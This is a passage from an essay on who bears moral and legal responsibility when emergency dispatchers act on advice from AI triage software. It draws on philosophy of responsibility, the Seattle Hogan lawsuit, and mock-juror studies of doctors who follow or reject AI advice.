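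Whether that is a bad result depends on the consequences of the errors. Each of the 45 new errors leaves someone waiting for an ambulance who could have spoken to a nurse, while each of the 30 catches prevents a sick person from being wrongly diverted. Many services would accept that exchange, at least when they had ambulances to spare. The same rates would be much harder to defend for software that ranks waiting patients, because rejecting a good recommendation delays a sicker patient just as accepting a bad one does. In that case, the dispatchers' review would do more harm than good.

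Green and his critics therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Green doesn't want agencies to let algorithms run without a person, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't claim that just any human involvement is enough. They still differ on what an agency may assume before it has evidence. Green would presume that oversight doesn't work until the agency shows that it does. That seems right for a prompt that can send a sick caller away from an ambulance. A centre could provide much of the evidence by having experts review a sample of calls to see how often its dispatchers reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

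## Who is morally responsible for a decision made on AI advice

In a hypothetical case, a woman calls an emergency centre because her father has bad back pain and feels faint. Software suggests the nurse line, and the dispatcher transfers the call. Her father dies of a burst artery while she waits for a nurse to answer. The centre tells the family that the software's suggestion was advisory and that the dispatcher was responsible. That may be true in one sense of "responsible" but false in another.

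### Kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility" in *Punishment and Responsibility*. Anything that helped to bring about a death is causally responsible for it, whether a person, a storm or a faulty cable. A person has role-responsibility for whatever her position gives her a duty to look after. She has liability-responsibility if legal or moral rules make her a proper target for punishment or blame. She has capacity-responsibility if she has the basic ability to understand and control her conduct, which a small child lacks. A dispatcher on shift has that ability, so the dispute is about the other three senses.

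Later philosophers have also separated blame from the duty to give an account. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, writes that when we judge a person responsible, we mean either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may rightly respond to her with resentment, gratitude, censure or praise. The dispatcher owes the daughter an explanation, but if it is a good one, the daughter may have no grounds to blame her.

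| Kind | What it means | Who has it after the wrong diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Helped to bring about the death | The dispatcher, and also the people who built the software, set its threshold and switched it on |
| Role-responsibility | Had a duty that came with a position | The dispatcher for the call, managers for staffing and tools, the provider for testing |
| Duty to give an account | Must explain what she did and why | Everyone with a role in the decision |
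| Blameworthiness | Deserves censure | Depends on what each of them could know and do |

A manager who says that the dispatcher "bears final responsibility" is usually right about her role, since the call was hers to handle. The family may well take this to mean that she is to blame, which doesn't follow. The responsibility that comes with a role rests on authority, so people can have it for events they had no power to prevent. For example, a fire chief has to answer for a call he never heard, but people don't blame him for not hearing it.

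### What blame requires

Matthias draws on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza for the usual conditions of moral responsibility. A person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it, can freely form a decision, and can choose from a suitable set of alternatives. Philosophers generally call the first requirement the knowledge condition and the other two the control condition.

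Having a button to press isn't enough to satisfy the control condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person "in the loop" may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. She may also lack the information to use her influence well, or not understand what the system can do. Their example, from the debate on autonomous weapons, is an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on.

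Ignorance is only sometimes an excuse. Greenberg's *What does it say about me* describes Hart's account of negligence as resting on the common idea that people are responsible only if they had the capacity to do otherwise. On that view, the dispatcher's responsibility depends on what she could have found out as well as what she knew. Her ignorance is partly her fault if she had time to ask whether the father had ever had trouble with his arteries and didn't bother, but not if she had no time to ask. So a dispatcher who lacks the conditions for meaningful review deserves less blame for failing to catch a wrong recommendation.

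### The argument behind the label

Centres and vendors rarely spell out why an advisory label should settle who is responsible. The reasoning seems to go like this:

1. Whoever makes the final decision controls the outcome.
2. Whoever controls an outcome and can foresee it is responsible for it.
3. The dispatcher makes the final decision.
4. Responsibility for one outcome belongs to one party.

Therefore the dispatcher alone is responsible.

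Premise 2 applies only to someone who can foresee the outcome, but the argument is missing a premise that the dispatcher could foresee it. In the invented case, she probably couldn't foresee much, because most people who call about back pain have nothing wrong with their arteries.

Premise 1 is true in the limited sense that the dispatcher could have kept the man in the queue for an ambulance, and he might then have lived. But "final" means that she acted last, which leaves open how much of the outcome was up to her. In the Swedish trial, the advice changed many choices that dispatchers were free to make differently, so the people who built and deployed the software also had some control over those choices. Managers who decide how many ambulances to run have some control over nearly every call.

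Premise 3 holds for many tools but not all. No dispatcher decides the calls that New Orleans' agent filters out. On a diverted call, a nurse usually decides after the dispatcher, since she can order an ambulance. The argument would then move responsibility from the dispatcher to the nurse, which few people who use the label seem to want.

Premise 2 is reasonable if "responsible" means having to give an account, but it is too strong if it means being to blame. A surgeon may know that one patient in a hundred dies in a certain operation, perform it well for good reasons, and lose a patient. She controlled what she did and foresaw the risk, but she did nothing wrong. Blame also requires that the person acted without a good enough reason.

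Premise 2 also applies to people other than the dispatcher. The provider could foresee that its software would suggest the nurse line for some dangerously ill callers, even though it could not foresee this man's death. If it tested the software properly, it knows roughly how many such callers to expect. The centre's managers could have asked for that figure before they switched the prompts on.

Even if the first three premises are true, they show only that the dispatcher is responsible, and the provider and the centre could be responsible too. Anyone who uses the label to clear them also needs premise 4, the claim that responsibility belongs to one party.

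In one simple counterexample, a pharmacist puts the wrong dose on a bottle, and a nurse gives that dose to a patient without checking the chart. Either could have prevented the harm with ordinary care. Most people would blame both, and the nurse's carelessness is no reason to think the pharmacist was careful.

Blame has no fixed total, but premise 4 may seem plausible partly because people think of responsibility as if it were money. If a court orders $100,000 in compensation, every dollar the hospital pays is one the pharmacy doesn't have to pay.

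A better reason is the idea that a free adult's choices are her own. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. He is writing about weapons, but the principle would also cover a dispatcher who freely accepts a prompt. At most, it shows that nobody else is responsible for her act of transferring the call. The provider is responsible for selling software that does badly on back pain, and the death resulted from both actions.

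Premise 4 also conflicts with premise 2 when the provider and the dispatcher both had some control and could both foresee the harm, because premise 2 then makes both responsible while premise 4 allows only one. To keep both premises, a defender of the label would have to show that nobody except the dispatcher had significant control.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a proof by Braham and van Hees about groups that reach a decision by combining their members' judgments on several criteria. If the group's procedure always leaves someone responsible for the outcome and never fragments responsibility among several people, it must be a dictatorship, in which one member determines the decision. The proof doesn't strictly apply to a dispatch centre, which isn't a committee, but it suggests that having exactly one responsible person for every outcome would require one person who decides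 everything. Dispatchers don't decide everything, because they depend on software, protocols and a fixed number of ambulances.

### Three calls

In one version of the case of the man with back pain, the dispatcher has eight seconds to decide. The next call is ringing, the centre expects her to clear each prompt before she answers, and the prompt suggesting the nurse line looks sensible, so she accepts it. She helped to cause the man's death, the call was her job, and she owes his family an account. But she deserves little blame, because she couldn't have learned in eight seconds that the pain came from an artery.

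That might change if she had a safe choice that needed no further information. If ambulances were available and her training told her to keep any caller she was unsure about, eight seconds was enough time to do that. It would also change if she had already seen the software make the same mistake with back pain and told nobody. Otherwise, the question is whether the people who decided that eight seconds was enough are responsible.

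Suppose the same prompt appears on a quiet night, when no other call is waiting and the dispatcher has time to ask four or five more questions. She asks none, and the man dies. She is clearly more to blame than the dispatcher who had eight seconds, though perhaps less than she would be without the prompt. If the software had been right about similar callers for two years, relying on it was a little like relying on a good colleague.

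The provider sold the same software with the same fault in both cases. If responsibility came in a fixed amount, the provider would be less responsible on the quiet night only because the dispatcher had time to spare, which is hard to believe. The dispatcher can become more blameworthy without anyone else becoming less so, which is another reason to reject premise 4.

On the third call, the software correctly displays a cardiac arrest alert. The caller says that her husband has fainted but is breathing steadily and has just squeezed her hand. The dispatcher asks about his breathing again, gets the same answer and dismisses the alert. The caller is mistaken, and the man dies. In Copenhagen, only about one in 29 of the alerts that would have changed a dispatcher's decision was correct. If this centre's software is similar, the dispatcher had good evidence against the alert and acted on it.

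Her decision was reasonable, whatever happened afterwards. The log will still look bad, because it will show a correct alert and her click to dismiss it a few seconds later, but not the 28 similar alerts that she and her colleagues were right to dismiss.

The dispatcher would be to blame if she had dismissed the alert without asking anything. A one in 29 chance that a man's heart has stopped justifies a question that takes five seconds. So a dispatcher can have a duty to check an unreliable alert without having to obey it. A service can order its staff to follow every alert, but if it leaves the choice to them, it can't fairly complain merely because they chose not to follow one.

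Perhaps nobody is to blame for this death. The provider may have built the software well, and the service may have had good reasons to accept many false alerts to save a few more lives. The family is still entitled to hear those reasons, and the dispatcher can't give all of them.

### Moral crumple zones and many hands

In practice, an inquiry often focuses only on the person nearest the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator who had limited control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

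One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's cooling water. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

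The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level either. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but it also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but she objects that "human error" seldom refers to the errors of managers and control room designers. The filters had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved money.

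A dispatcher who checks a recommendation against a record that the software has also misread is in a similar position to those operators, because her screen shows nothing wrong.

Elish's cases don't show how common moral crumple zones are, since she chose accidents that illustrate the idea. She also gives a case where none formed. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer rather than the technicians. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software fault, and because the technicians had no way to tell that the machine had malfunctioned.

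Her reasons suggest that dispatchers are most likely to be blamed for failures that come to light quickly and can be traced to one person. A missed cardiac arrest leaves a recording, a name and a time-stamped alert, and a newspaper can report it the next day. A tendency to send callers with strong accents to the nurse line would emerge slowly, from statistics, and would be hard to pin on any single dispatcher.

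The opposite danger is that nobody takes the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. According to Elish, she listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. Nissenbaum also used the Therac-25 as an example, because the number of programmers and executives involved obscured what key individuals had done.

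Calling the AI "advisory" gives the family someone to hold responsible, the dispatcher, before anyone has looked at what the others did. This avoids the problem of many hands but risks creating a moral crumple zone.

To determine who is responsible, investigators should ask what each role required. The provider had to test the software on calls like the ones this centre takes. Someone had to approve the threshold, and someone had to make sure that dispatchers had time to think. If each of those decisions is recorded with a name and a date, an investigator can find out who failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that this gets harder as systems become more complex, but difficulty in finding the responsible people doesn't show that there are none.

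### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias makes the more radical claim that there may be no responsible person. He argues that a manufacturer transfers control of a machine to its operator by explaining in a manual what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. This arrangement fails for a machine that learns from experience, because its behaviour changes in use and nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting it. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what the machine will do, so neither has enough control to be blamed fairly. Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap*.

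Advisory systems add a person who checks the output, which seems to fill this gap. Matthias considers and rejects that solution in a footnote about software that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. He writes that the software is meant for places with no expert, and that if every machine could have an expert to control it, "nobody would need the machine in the first place".

This argument overlooks that dispatch centres employ people anyway and that software may catch some of what they miss. It is stronger where staff find the decision difficult, as the Swedish dispatchers did, because holding them responsible for the software's mistakes would mean holding them responsible for judgments they could barely make themselves.

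Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death, because we owe at least that to an enemy we kill. He thinks the enemy's relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why he died. If a weapon chooses its own targets for its own reasons, Sparrow thinks that neither its programmer, nor the commanding officer, nor the machine can fairly be held responsible, so armies shouldn't use it. He accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he expects armies to drop the requirement eventually because a human operator slows the weapon down.

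Something like this has already happened with calls about noise and fireworks, which software now answers on its own in several places. But a cardiac arrest alert is very different from Sparrow's weapon, because the alert has no aims of its own, and people chose what it should detect and how many false alerts to tolerate.

Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that armies already share out responsibility through the chain of command. Emergency services also have ranks, so a similar answer could work for a fire chief, a medical director and a dispatcher. It works less well for the AI provider, which is outside the chain of command.

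The disagreement depends largely on what we think people are responsible for. Matthias argues that statistics, such as how often a machine performs well, can't guarantee against errors and so don't help settle who is responsible. That seems right if the question is who is to blame for one unpredictable mistake. But a service that applies software to 100,000 calls a year is choosing an error rate, knowingly or not. The Copenhagen researchers could say how many cardiac arrests their software missed and how many false alerts it gave. A service with those figures can't foresee which callers will be harmed, but it knows that some will be, and we can fairly ask it whether the benefits justify that harm.

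In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers. So someone is usually responsible for the decision to use the software. The responsibility gap remains in a small group of cases where careful testing didn't reveal the fault and careful staff couldn't notice it. Matthias describes a familiar version of this, in which a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute delay, and nobody is to blame. People call that an accident, and advice from software can lead to accidents too.

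*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a responsibility gap more formally. A way of making decisions has a gap if, for some outcome, no participant is *counterfactually responsible*, meaning roughly that none of them could have prevented it by acting differently. By this test, a system with a working "reject" button never has a gap, because the dispatcher could always have pressed it. An advisory system can therefore easily pass a test for responsibility that leaves out the knowledge condition.

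### Accepting a role

Another reply is that professionals accept responsibility when they take the job. A dispatcher knows when she applies that she will have to make serious decisions in seconds, sometimes with poor information. She gets training, pay and the public's trust in return. If time pressure excused her from all responsibility, nobody would be responsible for decisions made in an emergency.

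This is a good argument that she has a duty to explain her decisions and deserves some blame when she falls below the standard of a competent colleague. It doesn't show that she is responsible for every fault in every tool her employer later buys. Seattle's dispatchers who joined before December 2023 took a job without live AI prompts, so they can hardly have agreed to take responsibility for those prompts.

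The argument also applies to the dispatchers' employer. Matthias writes that an operator signals that she accepts responsibility by putting a machine into operation. In a dispatch centre, the organisation puts the software into operation, and the dispatcher then finds it on her screen. If accepting a machine brings responsibility for it, the centre has accepted more responsibility than the dispatcher has.

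Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check" and accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous machines do. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible. High standing matters because a fire chief can refuse to use the software, demand more tests or switch it off. By labeling the software advisory, the chief can in effect accept responsibility in advance on the dispatcher's behalf.

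Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, take a more favourable view of advisory systems. In their study of AI for planning end-of-life care and for peer support, participants preferred software with clear limits. Sim and Choo suggest that systems which only advise, and which state explicitly who has authority to decide, "can help preserve moral clarity". This is plausible for a patient's wishes about her own death, because the patient both has the authority and knows most about the question, whereas a dispatcher often has the authority without the knowledge.

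Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions that the whole system, including the people who design and deploy it, should meet. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to those people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* requires that people can always trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

A diversion prompt fails the tracking condition if the centre wants to send sick callers an ambulance but the software mainly learned which calls are quick to transfer. It also fails if it can't understand a caller with a stammer. Dispatchers can't make the software respond to the right reasons by paying closer attention, so the people who choose and test it must bear part of the responsibility for tracking.

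The tracing condition requires "at least one" human, whereas premise 4 allows only one. An outcome can be traced to the dispatcher, the medical director who approved the prompts and the engineer who chose the training data. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't want tracing to be used just to find someone to blame. They warn that it may be unfair to hold people responsible who lack the relevant kind of control, however strong the political will to do so. Tracing should therefore not stop at the dispatcher, who had only eight seconds.

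### Whom people blame

Psychologists have tested how people divide blame between a person and a machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary driver controlled the car, and a secondary driver was supposed to step in if the primary one made a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

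When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether human or machine. When the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it, they blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies:

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cars with two drivers | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Comparison with cars that had one driver | 382 | 17.5 |
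| 3. A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Crashes described in realistic news articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. The same articles, with a representative national sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

A dispatcher who accepts a wrong prompt is much like a human who fails to correct a machine's driving, so these results suggest that people would blame the dispatcher more than the software. But the difference was small in the largest and most representative study, where participants gave the machine roughly 66 points of blame out of 100 and the human about three more. Since they blamed both heavily, they probably didn't believe that responsibility belongs to only one party.

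People may still blame a machine less when a human supervises it. In the second study, a machine that drove alone and killed someone received a blame score of 75.6. The same machine making the same mistake under human supervision scored 59.5, about 16 points lower. A provider might similarly reduce the blame its software receives by adding a person to approve the output, even if that person doesn't make the software safer.

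These figures don't show exactly what people were judging. In the first three studies, Awad and colleagues combined ratings of how blameworthy each driver was with ratings of how much each had caused the death, which are different kinds of responsibility. They also ask whether people who "blame" a car mean that someone deserves punishment, or only mean it as we do when we blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes. The crashes were also imaginary and lacked the details an inquiry would bring out.

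*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, studied the supervisors themselves. 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all those offered. An AI system left some participants all six actions and restricted others to four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

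People who could choose only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those who had two, four or six. They also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause it. There was no clear difference between having two, four or six actions. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues think they rarely did so because doing nothing couldn't save the drone, and call such an option a *pseudo-choice*.

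It is less clear whether people shifted the responsibility elsewhere. How responsible they held the developer didn't change with the number of actions they had. The paper's abstract says the same about the AI, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. The participants were also not professionals, and nobody was hurt when a drone crashed.

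If the finding carries over to dispatch, a dispatcher who can reject a prompt and send an ambulance instead has a real choice and will probably feel responsible for it. If no ambulance is free, rejecting the prompt may be a pseudo-choice.

Feelings and ratings like these matter because they help predict who will be blamed after an accident, and because a dispatcher who doesn't feel responsible may check less carefully. But they can't establish who deserves blame, because people can be wrong about that even when most of them agree. In Awad and colleagues' first study, a secondary driver who wrongly overrode a correct primary driver scored about 64 points higher than the primary driver. The dispatcher who dismissed a correct cardiac arrest alert would look just like that secondary driver to anyone who saw only the log. To judge her fairly, they would also need to know what the caller told her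 and how many of that week's other alerts were false.

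## Who is legally liable when advised decisions cause harm

The daughter of the man with back pain could try to sue the dispatcher who transferred the call, the agency that runs the centre, or the provider that sold the software. She would need a different argument against each. In an American court, calling the prompt advisory would probably help the provider a good deal but hardly help the agency.

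### What she would have to prove

The daughter would probably sue the dispatcher or the agency for *negligence*, which means carelessness that causes harm. She would have to show that the defendant owed her father a duty of care and failed to meet it, that this failure caused his death, and that the death caused a loss the law compensates.

The *standard of care* is how carefully the law expects someone to act, roughly as a competent person in the same job would have acted in the same circumstances. A dispatcher's protocol is good evidence of it. If the protocol required her to send an ambulance to an older man with sudden back pain and faintness, and she followed the prompt and transferred the call instead, a jury could well find her careless. If the protocol left the choice to her and most of her colleagues would also have transferred the call, she probably met the standard, even if the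 man came to harm.

*Causation* is often harder. The daughter has to show that her father would probably have lived if the dispatcher had sent an ambulance, and the agency will reply that many people with a burst artery die even when they reach a surgeon. If she blames the software, she also has to show that the dispatcher would have kept him in the queue without the prompt. This is the question of influence again, but about a single call. If we assume that prompts never put a dispatcher off a diversion she would have made anyway, then for a caller whom she diverted after a prompt:

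chance that the prompt made the difference = influence ÷ P(diverted | prompt shown)

American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. On the statistics alone, a prompt would therefore have to more than double the rate of diversion to be the probable cause of any one diversion. In the Swedish trial, the advice raised the rate at which dispatchers chose the recommended patient by 26.9 percentage points, to 80.9 percent, so it made the difference in only about a third of those choices. A patient who lost his place could show that the software changed many decisions and still fail to show that it changed the one in his case. Other evidence might establish this, such as a recording in which the dispatcher starts to send an ambulance and changes her mind when the prompt appears.

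The daughter might bring a *product liability* claim against the provider. In its strict form, this makes the seller of a defective product liable even if it took every care. The defect can be in the design, in the manufacture of a particular item, or in a missing warning. She might argue that the provider trained the software on too few calls about burst arteries, or knew that it did badly on back pain and never told the centre. So far, most American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to healthcare software, apparently because they see it as a tool that makes recommendations to a professional who decides. The advisory label therefore gives the provider some legal protection, though a court could take a different view of software whose recommendations nobody can easily check.

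### Suing a 911 centre

An employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so the daughter would sue the agency, which has a budget and probably insurance. The agency generally couldn't avoid liability by replying that its dispatcher made the final decision, because the dispatcher is its employee. The daughter could also blame the agency directly for switching on prompts it hadn't tested, or for giving dispatchers eight seconds to judge them.

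Her biggest obstacle may be *immunity*, a rule that blocks a claim even when the defendant was careless. American governments are immune from lawsuits except where they have agreed to accept them. The wording of state laws varies a lot, but many protect emergency call centres and their staff from claims of ordinary negligence and not from claims of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Gross negligence is far worse than a lapse, so a dispatcher who accepts a plausible prompt under pressure is very unlikely to have committed it. An agency might have, if it had complaints on file about back pain calls and left the prompts on. Some of these laws also protect companies that supply emergency communications systems, but the parties could dispute whether a law written with telephone networks in mind covers software that suggests a nurse line.

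Under a separate defence, the *public-duty doctrine*, a government's duty to protect the public is not a duty to any particular person, so an individual can't sue over a failure to protect her. The usual exception is a special relationship, which typically requires direct contact with the agency, an assurance of help, and reliance on that assurance. A 911 call provides the contact. If the dispatcher said that a nurse would look after the father, and the daughter therefore didn't drive him to a hospital ten minutes away, her case meets the other two requirements. An assurance from an AI agent, such as the one that tells New Orleans callers that 911 knows about their crash, could presumably count too, since the agency chose the words.

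Cities sometimes pay when their staff act on bad information. Seattle agreed to pay $1.86 million to the family of William Yurek, who died of a heart attack in 2021 (Fortune, 2023). Medics had waited outside his home for the police because of a caution note attached to the address. According to the family's lawsuit, the note concerned a previous tenant. The medics followed the record much as a dispatcher follows a prompt. A settlement sets no legal rule, so this one gives little indication of how a court would have decided.

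### The Hogan lawsuit

The best-known claim over Seattle's nurse line came from the estate of Pamela Hogan. It concerns diversion, not AI, because she died before the live prompts began.

Hogan, who was 71, called 911 on 8 April 2022 with severe knee pain. Beekman reports in *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman’s 10-hour ambulance wait* that a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, where she said she couldn't leave her bed to eat, drink or use the bathroom. The nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours. Hogan called 911 four more times that evening. When she told one dispatcher she had congestive heart failure, he answered, "We are not going to play that game." The ambulance came more than ten hours after her first call. She was no longer answering her phone, and the crew left after three minutes. Six weeks later, someone found her body beside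 her bed.

Her estate sued the city and its contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), in 2025. Hoodline's *Seattle 911 Nightmare* (2026), a weak source written with help from AI, says the estate accused them of gross negligence. If so, the estate may well have chosen that term because of the immunity rules.

The defendants relied heavily on causation. Hogan's phone showed a few outgoing calls about two days after the missed ambulance, so she may have lived for some time afterwards. Nobody carried out an autopsy, and the medical examiner's office gave the cause of death as probable heart disease, not the knee problem. The estate's medical experts answered that lying immobile during the wait had probably worsened her heart condition. The examiner's office also found receipts and food in the apartment from before her calls, but none from after them.

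Judge David Keenan refused to dismiss the case because too many facts were in dispute. He later found that the city had owed Hogan a duty of care, so Seattle could not avoid the case simply by arguing that its duty was to the public at large. He also declined to rule out the city's responsibility for the actions of the company it had contracted to run the nurse line.

The trial was due in September 2026, but at the end of July the estate dropped its claim against the city and, a few hours later, settled with AMR on confidential terms. Washington law requires cities to disclose their settlements, but the city was no longer a party when AMR settled. One lawyer suggested to Beekman that the order of events might be "legal gamesmanship". No court has decided whether it was negligent to divert Hogan or to leave her waiting.

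In a similar case today, the estate would also ask whether the software had shown a prompt, what threshold the department had set, and how often such prompts had been wrong. A confidential settlement could keep the answers from the public.

### Disclaimers and indemnities

AMR also paid for the city's defence, so the lawsuit won't cost Seattle taxpayers anything. A promise to cover another party's legal costs or damages in this way is called an *indemnity*, and it doesn't change who was careless.

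A disclaimer in a vendor's contract binds the people who agree to it. The daughter in the invented case agreed to nothing, so the provider can't use the disclaimer alone to defeat her claim. It might help indirectly, as evidence that the provider warned the centre to check each prompt. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion post for doctors, gives disclaimers too much weight. It quotes typical wording such as "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions" and concludes that the clinician is responsible for whatever the tool gets wrong.

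The contract's wording matters much more between the agency and the provider. Suppose the agency pays the daughter $2 million and then asks the provider for half. If the contract gives the agency all responsibility for decisions, the agency may get nothing. If the contract indemnifies the provider, the agency may even have to pay the provider's lawyers. Contracts can shift liability long before a case reaches court (Medical Economics, 2025).

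*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) advises healthcare organisations to negotiate their licences carefully. In an interview with Stanford Medicine, Mello recommended pushing back on liability disclaimers and judging each tool by how likely it is to be wrong, how likely someone is to catch the error, how much harm would follow, and how likely an injured person is to win compensation. If a tool wrongly prompts a dispatcher to divert a call, the error is unlikely to be caught, because the dispatcher rarely learns what happened after the transfer. But a county with one small 911 centre has less bargaining power than a hospital chain, and an indemnity from a young software company is worth only as much as the company and its insurance can pay.

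### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Lawyers have thought more about AI advice in medicine than in dispatch, though they have had few cases to work with. Neel Guha and a colleague studied 51 malpractice cases that alleged physical injury from AI or other software, and Kusterbeck reports that most involved defective or malfunctioning software. Courts still have little precedent for deciding whether a doctor should have followed AI advice that seemed sound.

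In 2019, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what existing American law implied. They described eight scenarios, which vary in whether the AI recommends standard or nonstandard treatment, whether the recommendation is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. The results reduce to a small table:

| Treatment the doctor gives | Patient unharmed | Patient harmed |
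|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not liable | Probably not liable |
| Nonstandard | Not liable | Probably liable |

Each cell contains one scenario in which the doctor followed the AI and one in which she rejected it, and her liability is the same in both, whatever the AI recommended. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that the safest way for a doctor to use AI was "as a confirmatory tool". She can't get into legal trouble by following it when it agrees with standard practice. But using AI only to confirm decisions loses much of its benefit, since it can improve on standard practice only by sometimes recommending something else.

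According to HealthExec, they thought the law would probably change to let doctors defend a departure from standard care by citing an AI's advice well before courts held them liable for rejecting such advice. This seems plausible because courts usually accept that competent doctors can disagree, which protects those who stay with older methods.

For a dispatcher, the protocol plays the legal role that standard treatment plays for a doctor. If the protocol calls for an ambulance and the AI prompt recommends the nurse line, she is legally safer sending the ambulance. Once the centre makes the prompt part of the protocol, she largely loses that protection and may need a reason to reject the prompt.

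### What mock jurors thought

Juries don't always judge liability as legal scholars do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the four scenarios in which the patient is harmed. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356; most of the others had failed comprehension questions. Each person read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

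The average ratings are easiest to understand when we sort them by the dose that the doctor gave:

| Dose given | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

On the analysis by Price and colleagues, only whether the doctor gave the standard dose should matter, but participants' ratings also depended on whether she followed the AI's recommendation. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.68 points, whatever the AI had recommended. Following the AI raised it by 1.22 points, nearly twice as much.

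However, the study's design favors the AI. The doctor's choice always harmed the patient, so any doctor who rejected the AI's advice had rejected advice that turned out to be right. Some participants may have been punishing her for that in hindsight, not for disagreeing with a computer. A real jury would also hear experts from both sides and then deliberate.

The effect may also be fading. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They found the same pattern, but the AI's support now added only 0.42 points and the standard dose 0.29. They also asked 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors rated a colleague who accepted standard advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31, so the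 tendency isn't confined to laypeople. These doctors came from four academic hospitals, and doctors elsewhere might be less comfortable with AI.

None of this shows whether a doctor would have been better off with no AI at all. A second group of researchers, led by Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird, included that comparison in a 2025 experiment. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 members of the public judged a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or cancer. Some read that no AI was involved, some that the AI had missed the problem too, and some that it had found it. Others also learned how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share in each group who sided with the patient:

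| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

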